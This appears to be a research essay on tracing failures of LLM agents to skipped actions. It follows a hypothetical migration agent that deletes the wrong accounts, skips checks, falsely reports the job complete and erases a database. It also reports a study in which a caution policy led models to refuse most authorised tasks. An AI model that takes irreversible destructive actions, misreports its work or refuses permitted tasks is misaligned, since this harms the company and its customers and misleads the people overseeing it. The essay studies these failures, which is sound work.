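Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ is the state of the world and aₜ is the agent's action. s′ₜ₊₁ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly. It still breaks eggs when the task is to make an omelette, because it can't get the reward any other way.

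The agent's starting state, though the obvious baseline, works badly in a world that changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can never be restored. With this baseline and either of two finely graded penalties, the agent took the sushi off the belt. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Inaction became the baseline because it separates the agent's effects from other changes in the world.

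The comparison can still go wrong if the baseline is a world where the agent does nothing from the start of the run. In another test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a disturbance. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a stepwise baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. To include delayed harm in the penalty, they let both worlds run on without further action and compare them along the way.

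Their measure of distance, which they call relative reachability, is

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

where S is the set of all possible states and R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is the average loss of access to other states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the migration has ten possible states and that the lost accounts exist in six of them. If the agent does nothing at step 38, it can still reach all ten. If it erases the old database, it can reach only the four without the accounts, so d = 6/10. With a task reward of 1 and β = 3, the erasure earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the agent does better to leave the database alone.

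If the agent does nothing at step 38, the actual state and the baseline state are the same and d is 0. With the stepwise baseline, this is true at every step, whatever the inaction leads to. The penalty can deter an agent from destroying records, but an agent that watched a scheduled job delete the accounts, when it could have cancelled the job, would receive no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a related failure. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so a baseline of inaction always leads to a crash. An agent driving the car is then not penalized for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but say that this is hard to define without reference to the task. A competent driver follows the road, so their suggestion replaces inaction with something close to the professional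 default.

The migration is less like driving, because the databases mostly stay the same until the agent acts. If the agent had stopped at step 4, the company would have had an unfinished migration but would still have had all its records. Doing nothing is therefore a reasonable fallback for this agent when it is unsure, but a poor standard for judging what it left out of a run it completed.

### Comparing actions or comparing outcomes

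Two formal definitions of harm from 2022 use defaults in different places. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what somebody did with a default action. If a is the actual action, ā the default action, x the circumstances and y the outcome, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have produced, and U measures how good an outcome is for the affected person. Suppose a patient dies untreated when a treatment was available that cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, a doctor whose guidelines required the treatment did a harm of 0.6. For a bystander with no duty to the patient, the default is not to treat, so the harm is 0.

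Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the result with a default utility d instead. An event harms a person if two conditions hold:

- the person's utility in the actual outcome is below d;
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They add a condition for what they call strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. A self-driving car that hits a fence to avoid a more serious crash may harm its passenger without strictly harming him.

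Both papers discuss a standard case of failing to help, in which Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. Here Bob's utility is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them. For Richens and colleagues, Alice's default action is to keep her clubs, so the harm is max{0, 0 − 0} = 0. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand the clubs over, and the harm of withholding them is max{0, 1 − 0} = 1. For Beckers and colleagues, Bob has no claim to the clubs in the ordinary case, so d = 0. Alice does him no harm because his utility is not below the default. If he had good reason to expect the clubs, as a golfer's caddy might after receiving a set every season, then d = 1, both conditions hold and she harms him.

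Richens and colleagues then add a thief called Eve, who will rob Bob unless he is holding a golf club. Alice owes Bob nothing and knows nothing about Eve. She keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. Let Bob's utility be 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if he is left in peace without clubs, and 1 if he has the clubs. On the default-action definition, Eve causes a harm of 0.5 and Alice causes none. On the default-utility definition, Eve harms Bob only if d is above 0, and any such d also makes Alice's omission a harm, because giving him the clubs would have led to a better outcome.

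Alice is in the position of the Queen who did not water the flowers. A default outcome sets a standard for how things should have gone, but it doesn't specify who was supposed to make them go that way. Beckers and colleagues could avoid this problem, since most of their account works with other definitions of causation. If they used one that includes a normality ordering, failing to give a gift that nobody expected would no longer count as a cause.

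The causal definition they actually use is a later version of Halpern and Pearl's repair to the but-for test, and it faces an objection like Sartorio's about the man on the beach and the sharks. In an example from Richens and colleagues, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired and imagine the rescue, the soldier lives, so the officer's failure counts as harmful under this definition even though no rescue could have succeeded.

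Default actions also have a weakness. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine, after which the patient suffers a rare allergic reaction much worse than the illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the harm is zero by definition. Richens and colleagues reply that the default should be "no treatment" when the question is whether the medicine was harmful.

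The same problem arises if the company writes better rules for reporting and comparing, and its next agent follows them all but still loses records because it misread an instruction. If the default is to follow the rules, the agent's behaviour harmed nobody. The locked-out customers are evidence that the rules were missing something, and comparing the run with a default outcome reveals this. A company could therefore use a default outcome to decide which runs to investigate, and default actions to decide which omissions in those runs to correct.

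The default also influences what a cautious agent does. Richens and colleagues propose that an agent should maximise U − λh, where λ is how strongly it avoids harm. The default action always has h = 0, since nothing can be worse than itself. As λ grows, the agent moves towards the default, or towards another action that is just as harmless. A very cautious agent therefore tends to do nothing if that is the default, but if the default is comparing row counts before an erasure, it compares them.

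### Where an agent's norms come from

Most of the norms for an agent come from the people who deploy it. They write the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. The user adds a task and may attach conditions. Tools also carry norms, since each has a schema that lists the information it needs to run. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that such requirements should determine when an agent has to pause. They distinguish cases where information is missing, where the agent cannot confirm a fact, and where nobody has clearly approved an action. They argue that the system's configuration should specify what needs approval, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive.

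The unreported backup and the skipped comparison fit their second category. The unasked question fits the first less well. In their example, a manager tells an agent to give Sarah a bonus, and the payroll call must specify which Sarah, how much and why. A tool for deleting accounts may need only a list of account numbers, which the migration agent can fill in under either meaning of "inactive", so nothing is missing from the call. The company could change this by making the tool require a reason for each deletion, with "closed by the customer" as one of the choices.

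Professional practice and the law supply norms that nobody wrote for the particular agent. English criminal law is a useful model because it has had to pick out a few omissions from an endless number. People are not generally liable for failing to prevent harm, but some have a duty to act. Greasley (2023), in *How Omissions Aren’t Special*, gives these examples from court cases:

- a parent has to feed her child;
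- someone with a critically sick relative in the house has to call an ambulance;
- a railway employee whose job is to close a gate has to close it;
- a person who started a fire has to put it out or call the fire brigade.

The gatekeeper is the closest match for an agent. Closing the gate is part of the gatekeeper's job, and comparing the row counts is part of the agent's, even if the instructions for this migration did not mention it. The fire is a useful model too, because the duty comes from what the person has already done. At step 20 the agent put the company's records in danger by deleting the wrong accounts, so on this model it had a duty from step 21 to look for the damage and repair it. It had no such duty at step 4, because it had not harmed anything yet, so only the job itself could oblige it to ask.

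An agent cannot be prosecuted, so a duty of this kind only helps an investigator decide which omissions to report. Greasley's definition of an omission is useful here because it depends partly on context. Greasley counts as an omission a failure to do something that a person clearly had a duty to do, that they would have done in the ordinary course of things, or that any decent person in their position would have done. These descriptions correspond to three of the five defaults, and the table shows that an act can fit one description without fitting the others.

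Greasley also argues that actions need the same filtering. In one case, a man filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to someone who injected himself and died. The court held that the man had not caused the death, although the death depended on what he did. In another case, a woman supplied heroin to her sister, watched her become fatally ill and did not call an ambulance in time. The court found her guilty of manslaughter because she had helped to create the danger by supplying the drug and then failed to act.

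When no written norm covers a case, the best substitute is the professional default, meaning what a contractor would be expected to do on the first day. If the task is too new to have an established practice, the agent can take the reversible steps and leave the irreversible one to a person. In the migration, that means copying the tables and postponing the erasure. If a loss occurs anyway, the report on the run should state that no norm covered the missing action, because inventing a rule afterwards and blaming the agent for breaking it would hide the gap.

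Norms can also conflict. A system prompt might tell the agent not to interrupt staff during the day, while good practice is to ask about an unclear deletion. On McGrath's account, violating one applicable standard is enough, so the failure to ask is a cause of the loss even though the agent obeyed the prompt. That is acceptable in a report written after the event, which can include both norms and list the conflict among the things to correct. But an agent that has to choose at step 4 needs a single answer. The company can provide one by ranking its norms in advance, for instance by stating that no later user instruction overrides a safety rule. Without a ranking, the agent can often satisfy both norms by postponing the deletion and asking in the evening.

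### "Always" and "never" rules in a long conversation

An agent may not follow a rule even while it is in force. Gamage tested how long agents keep following their rules in 4,416 conversations with 12 models. Each agent worked on a simulated fault in a web application and, at turn 2, read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were "always" rules, including the incident number rule mentioned in the first section, and five were "never" rules, including bans on bullet points and the word "however". At some point between turn 5 and turn 25, the agent had to write a summary of the incident, and a program checked it against each rule.

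Four of the models have results for each rule. The table shows how often these models kept three of the rules at turns 5 and 25 in conversations without extra material. Each figure comes from 30 conversations.

| Model | Never use bullet points | Always include the incident number | Always end with a fixed marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |
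| Nemotron 120B | 77% → 63% | 37% → 100% | 43% → 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The ban on bullet points accounts for most of the decline in Gamage's results, so the paper's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist is too general. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but otherwise the models followed the remaining "never" rules at least 87% of the time at every length tested. "Always" rules can fail too, since Qwen usually left out the required closing marker. Nemotron got better at following its "always" rules as the conversation went on.

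Gamage favours the explanation that the model attends less to the policy file as more text follows it. Another possibility is that an agent that includes the incident number may see it in its earlier replies and copy it, while an agent that avoids bullet points has no such example to copy. Gamage accepts that the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

If copying is part of the explanation, the good result for the incident number is weak evidence that agents won't skip checks. "Compare the row counts before you erase the source" is also a requirement, but the agent has to meet it only once, at step 38, with no earlier examples of its own to copy. The experiment contains no rule of this kind, but it does show that someone who checks only for the incident number could wrongly conclude that an agent is obeying the whole policy. Gamage recommends repeating the rules at intervals.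 For a rule that applies at one moment, it would be simpler to show it to the agent whenever it calls the tool for erasing a database.

The decline is also a problem for using an agent's own behaviour as the default. Mistral usually avoided bullet points at turn 5 but usually used them at turn 25, so what is usual depends on the turn as well as the model.

### The cost of requiring everything

The professional default could require too many checks, because a company can always think of one more that a careful person might do. The law limits duties to act partly for a similar reason. Greasley discusses the legal scholar Andrew Simester's argument that a prohibition removes one option and leaves the rest of a person's life alone, while a duty to act takes up time the person could have spent on something else. An agent that is forbidden to erase the old database can still do the rest of the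 migration. But if it has to ask for confirmation at each of the 38 steps, and someone takes ten minutes to answer each time, it will spend more than six hours waiting.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured what happens when a written instruction makes agents more cautious. They gave seven models simulated work in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 scenarios, something was missing, such as approval or a required detail, and the agent should pause. In another 24, the user had supplied what was needed and the agent should go ahead. Each model worked through the scenarios both with and without a policy in its system prompt that told it to pause when something was missing.

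With the policy, GPT-4o paused in 83.3% of the scenarios where it should have, compared with 53.3% without it, but it completed only 1 of the 24 authorised tasks, down from 19. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 6 to 1 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 7 to 2. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think these models treated the policy as overriding the user's approval, so no confirmation was enough. But with the same policy, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 17 completed tasks to 19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11 to 15. With 24 authorised tasks, differences of two or three may be due to chance, but GPT-4o's drop is too large for that.

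If a company judged GPT-4o only by the scenarios in which the model should have paused, the policy would look like a clear success. A company that adds a rule after every loss should therefore also count the authorised tasks that its agents no longer finish.

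## At which step did an omission happen, and how can its effect be tested?

Suppose the company has decided that its agent should have asked what "inactive" meant. An engineer reading the log still needs to know where to look, and most methods for analysing failed runs give a step number. The wrong deletion clearly happened at step 20, but the question is missing from every step between 4 and 37, and none of those steps looks more at fault than the others.

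### The earliest correction

Many of these methods follow Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, and in each run human experts marked the agent and the step that they held responsible. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write its criterion as a formula. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step i. The decisive step is

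i* = min { i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }

which is the earliest step whose correction turns the failure into a success.

In the migration, this is step 4, when the agent could first have asked what "inactive" meant. If it had asked then, the person who wrote the instruction would have replied that it meant closed, and the agent would have deleted the right accounts. The log entry for step 4 shows the agent listing the tables, which it had to do anyway. The criterion therefore identifies a step where the agent's only mistake was not asking.

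The formula takes the minimum because several steps usually qualify. Here, all 34 steps in the question's window do. If the formula took the maximum instead, the decisive step would be step 37, the last chance before the erasure.

A third choice is to place each omission at the step where the agent misses the deadline in the rule requiring that action. The deadline for asking is missed with the deletion at step 20, and the deadlines for reporting and comparing are missed with the erasure at step 38.

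| Rule for choosing the step | Not asking | Not reporting | Not comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chance to act | 4 | 13 | 21 |
| Last chance to act | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Step at which the agent breaks a company rule | 20 | 38 | 38 |

Asking the missing question at the first chance would have done the most good, since it would also have prevented the wrong deletion. The last chance is the natural place for a final safeguard, such as a prompt before any erasure. The third choice has a practical advantage because the log records the deletion and the erasure, so a program can find those entries and search backwards for the action that should have come before them.

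### Failures with no decisive step

Naagarajan and Streif measured how many failures have a decisive step that a computer can confirm. Their collection of runs, SILENT-Bench, uses τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Each task comes with a list of the correct database changes. A program replays the first step of a failed run, applies the correct changes to the resulting database, and checks whether it reaches the right state. The program repeats this after the first two steps, the first three, and so on. If the correct changes stop working after some step, that step is decisive because it put the goal out of reach. If they still work after the last step, the failure counts as an omission.

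In 596 failed runs by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the program found a decisive step in 66, or 11.1%. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. In the other 530 runs, the agent could still have done the missing work at every step, including the last, so no single step made failure inevitable.

A benchmark needs a label for every run, so in these cases Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is either its hand-off to a human or the last step where it used a tool. That point is almost always at the end of the run. In a separate set of runs, always choosing the last step, without reading the run, was correct for 96% of Llama-3.1-8B's retail failures, 88% of its airline failures and 67% of the airline failures of the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

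The rule does much worse when agents fail by doing something harmful. Airline failures by two other models, Gemma and Qwen, included more wrong changes to the database, and the rule was right 41% of the time for Gemma and 15% for Qwen. Among 38 failures whose decisive step the program had confirmed, the best rule based on position alone scored 44%. Random guessing scored 43%, which is high only because the runs are so short.

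The convention also affects how well a model appears to judge failed runs. GPT-4o read the 32 failed airline runs of at least six steps by the larger Llama. It named one of the first two steps in 18 runs and the labelled step in only six. This low score may reflect a difference in definitions, because looking for an early cause is the right approach under the Who&When criterion.

Naagarajan and Streif tested this with another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, by telling it that the decisive step of an omission is the one where the agent gives up. The judge's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the smaller Llama's airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the larger one's, and it still got right every run it had got right before. Always naming the last step was more accurate, at 88% and 67% on the same runs. Much of the judge's error was therefore a disagreement about whether to name an early cause or the end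 of the run. That was not the only problem, since the judge was still wrong on 69% of the larger model's runs.

A step's position also helps predict the label on Who&When, although the labeled steps come earlier in the run. In the larger of its two parts, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, slightly more often than the best method in the original paper (25.4%). Several later systems do much better than either.

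The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step varies widely. Naagarajan and Streif found such a step in none of 30 airline failures by Mistral's model, but in 87.4% of 199 telephone-support failures by GPT-4.1. For a coding agent, the share was 7.6% when the program applied the reference repair after each step and re-ran the software's tests, and 52.4% when the program checked only whether the repair still fitted the changed files. Anyone who sorts failures into omissions and harmful actions in this way should define "still possible".

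The replay is also limited for studying omissions because it assumes that somebody makes all the remaining changes correctly. It proves that the task was still possible, but not that the agent would have completed it after asking one question.

### Definitions that leave omissions out

A benchmark can also exclude omissions through its definition of an error. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and built a benchmark called TRAVERSE from them. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. A step counts as a mistake only if it meets three conditions:

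- it is a decision that changes the state of the task, meaning a thought or action that the agent commits to, rather than a passive look at the environment;
- it was wrong on the evidence that the agent had at the time;
- it leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Listing the tables at step 4 fails the first condition because it only reads the database. Most of the steps at which the agent could have asked its question fail for the same reason. An annotator would therefore mark the deletion at step 20, or step 3 if the agent had written down its reading of "inactive" as a settled fact. Marking step 3 would record a false assumption, which is something the agent did. Either way, the annotation would leave out the unasked question.

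This may help to explain why none of the 6,967 mistakes classified in Rahman and colleagues' study was labelled as guessing at an ambiguous instruction instead of asking. That was one of the 88 types of mistake they had listed beforehand. Other explanations are possible. Agents working on benchmark tasks often have nobody to ask, and the two models that sorted the mistakes agreed poorly on the finest categories. Skipped checks do appear, though verification and testing faults together make up only 2.6% of the mistakes.

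The second condition would be worth keeping in a definition that covered omissions. A missing action would then count only from the step at which the agent could have known it was due. For the empty backup, that is step 13, right after the tool reported a file size of zero, so it would be unfair to penalize the agent for not reporting the problem at step 10.

Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, which they describe as failures that build up gradually. In some of these runs, the agent may have kept missing the same chance, but the published counts are not enough to tell.

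*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) excludes silent omissions in a different way. Its method must quote the agent's mistaken commitment from the step itself, along with the instruction or earlier result that it contradicts, and it discards any error for which it cannot quote both. This prevents a model from inventing faults. But if the agent erases the old database without mentioning row counts, the method has nothing to quote about the missing comparison. It can detect the omission only if the agent claims something false, as it does when it announces that the migration is complete.

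Other definitions cover omissions more readily. The method in *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) can flag a step because of "an omitted necessary operation". *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause as the first divergence from a correct execution. That can cover a question the agent failed to ask, but it works best when there is only one correct way to proceed. For example, one careful agent might ask at step 4, while another might list the tables first and ask at step 5. The recorded run diverges from the first agent's run at step 4 and from the second agent's at step 5.

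### Adding the missing action

The insertion test avoids the argument about labels by putting the missing action into the run and observing what happens. For an omitted action x and a step t in its window, it works as follows:

1. Restore the databases, the files and the agent's conversation to their state just before step t.
2. Carry out x and add it, with its real result, to the record that the agent sees.
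3. Let the agent continue to the end and note whether the harm occurs.
4. Repeat many times, since the agent may continue differently each time.

The effect of the addition is

Δ(x, t) = P(harm | x added at step t) − P(harm | nothing added)

A negative Δ means the action prevents harm, though its size also depends on how the run continues after the change. In the recorded migration the company lost its records, so the simplest comparison sets the second term to 1. If an agent shown the row counts at step 21 always notices the missing accounts and restores them, the first term is 0 and Δ is −1.

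The Who&When criterion replaces a step instead of adding one, which mixes the effect of a missing check with the effect of removing a harmful action. If we replace the erasure at step 38 with a comparison of row counts, the old database survives that step whatever the comparison shows, because the erasure is gone. Adding the comparison before the erasure and letting the agent go on tests the check alone, because the records then survive only if the result changes what the agent does next.

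Adding the omitted step also makes the run longer, and any interruption might prompt the agent to look again at its work. A sensible control adds an irrelevant step instead, such as a command that prints the date. If the irrelevant step also turns some failures into successes, only the difference between the two success rates can be attributed to the omitted step.

The experimenter also has to choose between adding the missing action and adding a reminder to perform it. Adding the reminder "compare the row counts" tests whether the agent would follow such advice, so it is the better test for a company that plans to change its instructions. If the company instead plans to build the check into its tool for erasing databases, adding an actual comparison is better, because it tests what the agent would do with the result.

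When the omitted action is a question, the test must also supply an answer. If the experimenter supplies the correct answer at once, the test measures the value of asking someone who always replies. To measure the value of asking the real administrator, the test should reproduce how often she replies in time. If she answers only three messages in ten before the agent moves on, and the loss follows whenever she does not, then Δ for the question is −0.3 instead of −1.

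The test may identify a window of steps instead of a single step. Under the assumptions above, adding the comparison at any of its 17 steps prevents the loss, so Δ is −1 throughout. The same holds for the question at all 34 steps of its window if someone always answers. The test thus measures each window, which was previously a guess. To distinguish an early question from a late one, the experimenter has to count other harms besides the final loss. If the harm is the wrong deletion, a question at steps 4 to 20 prevents it as long as it comes before the deletion, but a later question does not.

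Testing every missed chance in the migration would take 76 insertions, but seven would be enough. Three would add the question at its first chance, just before the deletion, and at its last chance. The other four would add the report and the comparison, each at the start and end of its window. With 20 re-runs per insertion, that makes 140 re-runs, plus the controls.

### Letting the agent choose again

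Another approach is to return the agent to a step and let it choose again, without deciding beforehand what it should have done. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this by resampling. The method keeps the recorded actions before a chosen step, draws a new action there from the same model, runs forward many times, and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. It can also force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the agent's history, or substitute another model. None of these five operations adds a step, although forcing an action comes close. After a forced comparison, the agent decides what to do next and may still take the action that the comparison replaced.

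Resampling has the advantage of needing no list of norms, but for omissions it gives a very different answer from insertion. Suppose the migration agent has a 0.02 chance of comparing row counts at each step from 21 to 37, and that a comparison always saves the records. If we resample one of these steps and keep the others as recorded, the chance of loss falls from 1 to 0.98. If we resample all 17, it falls to 0.98¹⁷, or about 0.71. Inserting a comparison lowers it to 0.

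The next table gives the reduction in the chance of loss for three agents that produced the same log but differ in how often they compare row counts.

| Test | Never compares | 2% chance per step | 10% chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample one step | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Resample all 17 steps | 0 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Add the comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Resampling makes an omission look less harmful the more habitual it is. An agent that never compares row counts gets a score of 0 at every step, because it also skips the comparison in every resample. This is a numerical version of Beebee's objection about the negligent dog owner.

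The measured effect also depends on the control. If the experimenter compares the insertion with fresh continuations from step 21 instead of with the recorded run, the agent will sometimes compare the row counts unprompted. The chance of loss without the insertion is then 0.71, and the insertion lowers it by 0.71. Comparing with the recorded run gives a larger figure. Both are correct, but the larger one describes the effect of the missing check in this run, while the smaller one describes what a company would gain by making the check compulsory for this agent from step 21 onwards.

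In practice, Shah's method lets later steps change when it resamples an earlier one. When it resamples step 21, the agent also makes new choices at steps 22 to 37, so the reduction is 0.29. Resampling step 37 gives a reduction of only 0.02. Shah recognises that early steps can look important merely because later choices change with them. He therefore identifies a "point of commitment", the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically significant effect.

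For a rare action, that step depends on the number of re-runs, even when the agent and its omission are the same. With the kind of interval Shah uses for the difference, the records have to be saved in roughly four re-runs before the interval excludes zero. With 20 re-runs per step, that requires a reduction of about 0.2, which the agent reaches only with 11 or more steps to go, so the method would identify a step around 27. With 100 re-runs, it would identify one around 36.

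Shah also uses the Shapley value to divide the effect among steps that matter only in combination. For the skipped comparison, the 17 steps would still share a total of only 0.29, or less than 0.02 each, because the method compares them with what the agent does when it chooses again.

Resampling is still useful for testing whether a second attempt would have gone better. For the 2% agent, a second attempt would have helped 29% of the time. If insertion has a large effect and resampling a small one, another attempt is unlikely to help, and the agent or its instructions need to change.

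Shah has checked the method only on small artificial models with known answers. In one of them, a failure happened only if two steps both went wrong, and the method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing. The correct total was 0.91. This is good evidence that the calculation works, but little evidence of how the method performs on real agents. The method does not cover tools with real side effects.

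### Methods that run the counterfactual and methods that imagine it

In most work on failed runs, a person or a model reads the log and judges what would have happened otherwise, without re-running anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies failure. One study they cite derived 14 types of failure from 150 runs of multi-agent systems and reported that verification failures are also common in successful runs. Finding a skipped check in the log of a failed run therefore does not by itself show that the omission caused the failure.

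Under one proposed standard, a researcher who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the run to a midpoint, change only the supposed cause, let the same agent continue, and compare the result with a restored run that contains no change. The standard also permits a method of estimation that uses fewer resources, if it has been validated against such tests.

Several methods re-run at least part of a failed run, and the table shows what each one changes. The descriptions of Who&When Pro, DoVer, REFLECT, TraceElephant, CausalFlow, AgentLocate, RAFFLES and DuoTrace come from Pakhomov and Nijkamp.

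| Method | What it changes | Does the agent run again? |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Injects one error at a chosen step | Yes |
| DoVer | Edits a plan or message | Yes |
| REFLECT | Adds a repair message to the conversation | Yes |
| TraceElephant | Alters the input to a step | For three more steps |
| CausalFlow | Replaces a step | Where possible; otherwise it predicts the result |
| Causal Agent Replay (Shah) | Changes an action, a result, the history or the model | Yes |
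| SILENT-Bench (Naagarajan and Streif) | Applies the correct database changes after each step | No, only the database does |
| AgentLocate, RAFFLES, DuoTrace | Nothing | No |
| Liao and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, Deng and colleagues | Nothing | No |

None of these methods, as described, adds a missing action to an agent's run and lets the agent continue. REFLECT comes closest to the reminder version of the insertion test, since its repair message gives the agent information it can act on. It also uses a placebo message and a message at the wrong step as controls. SILENT-Bench comes closest to adding the action itself, but it adds the whole solution and does not involve the agent.

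The methods in the last two rows apply the Who&When criterion, or a similar one, by asking a model what a correction would have achieved. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the Who&When labels are also expert judgements. Deng and colleagues' method finds the labelled step in 48.9% to 52.7% of the Who&When runs, depending on the underlying model. This score measures how often a model agrees with an expert about what would have happened, not how often either is right.

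On 300 runs from Who&When Pro, the same method reaches 76.3% to 80.3%. These labels have a firmer basis because the researchers knew which error they had injected and where. But an injected error occurs at a definite step by design, unlike an omission such as failing to ask a question. The runs are also short, averaging 7.5 steps according to Raj and colleagues. The migration has 38 steps, and its omission begins 34 steps before the harm becomes irreversible.

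A counterfactual rerun can mislead if the saved state it starts from is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restored runs behave like the original, using 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program made the decisions, so no language model added variation. They restored each state five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. When the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

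An insertion test could go wrong in the same way. If the company's backup tool fails at random, a restored migration might produce a good backup, and the records would then survive with or without the added comparison. An experimenter who checked only that the restored copies agreed with one another would miss this. The experimenter also has to restore the run, add nothing, and check that it follows the original log. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the final result was the same in every case despite differences along the way, so comparing outcomes alone would not have exposed the fault. With a hosted language model, an exact match may be impossible because the same input can produce different outputs, so the experimenter then has to compare how often the loss occurs over many runs.

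The experimenter must also restore the right parts of the agent's environment. A comparison at step 21 changes only what the agent knows, so its test can start from copies of the databases as they stood at that step. A question at step 4 changes which accounts the agent later deletes, so its test has to start before the deletion and let the databases change along with the conversation.

The migration cannot meet this requirement now, because the old database is gone and its only backup is empty. The company could still build a small database of invented customers, give the agent the same ambiguous instruction, and test the three missing actions there.

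## What harm follows when an agent skips a check?

When the company adds the missing row-count comparison and re-runs the task on its invented customers, the comparison may save the records in some runs and not in others. Earlier sections assumed for simplicity that a comparison always works. In practice, a check only produces information, and the agent still has to understand that information and act on it while the old database exists.

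### Three conditions for a check to matter

In a run that is heading for a harm, a check prevents the harm only if it reveals the fault, the agent acts on what it learns, and there is still time. The probability that the check works is therefore

P = r × a × t

Here r is the probability that the check reveals the fault, a is the probability that the agent then does the right thing, and t is the probability that it does so early enough. Each probability is conditional on the earlier events, so the three do not have to be independent.

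Suppose the migration agent has already deleted the wrong accounts. The new database ought to be smaller than the old one, because the instruction was to drop some accounts, so a lower row count does not look wrong by itself. The agent sees the fault only if it also looks up how many customers closed their accounts, which it does in 80% of runs. In half of those runs it tries to restore the missing accounts, and in the other half it decides that the difference is what the instruction intended. One attempt in ten comes too late, because the agent erased the old database first and compared against a row count it had noted at step 4. This gives

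P = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

With these invented figures, skipping the comparison raises the chance of loss from 64% to 100%. The but-for test has a yes or no answer for any single run, but the company can't know that answer and can report only a 36% chance that the skipped comparison was a cause.

The formula also helps to decide what to improve. A comparison that always revealed the fault would raise P from 0.36 to 0.45. An agent that acted on the result nine times in ten would instead raise it to 0.65. Agents that see a warning sign and carry on have a low a, so a better check would help them little.

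Skipping a check does no harm when there is no fault to find. If 10 of every 100 migrations contain a wrong deletion, comparing row counts makes no difference in the other 90, but a company whose agents never compare them loses 3.6 more databases per 100 migrations than one whose agents always do.

### Skipped checks in runs that succeed

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted failed checks in systems where several language-model agents work as a team. To develop MAST, their list of 14 kinds of failure, human experts read 150 runs without a fixed set of categories, described what went wrong, and grouped the descriptions. The experts then labelled runs independently, compared their answers, and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. A language model applied the finished list to a larger collection of runs.

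Two of the 14 kinds of failure concern checking results. "No or incomplete verification" makes up 8.2% of all the failure labels in the collection, and "incorrect verification", where an agent checks a wrong result and accepts it, makes up 9.1%. These figures do not measure the proportion of runs that contained a skipped check. The models date from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and newer ones may differ.

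The first kind is an omission. In the second, the agent checked, but the check did not reveal the fault, so a rule requiring a check would change nothing.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues also found verification failures in many successful runs, so a skipped check in the log of a failed run does not prove that it caused the failure, though it may have.

Suppose an agent performs 100 migrations, makes a wrong deletion in 10 of them, and skips the row-count comparison in 80, whether or not the deletion was wrong. The table covers two cases, one in which the comparison always saves the records and one in which it never does.

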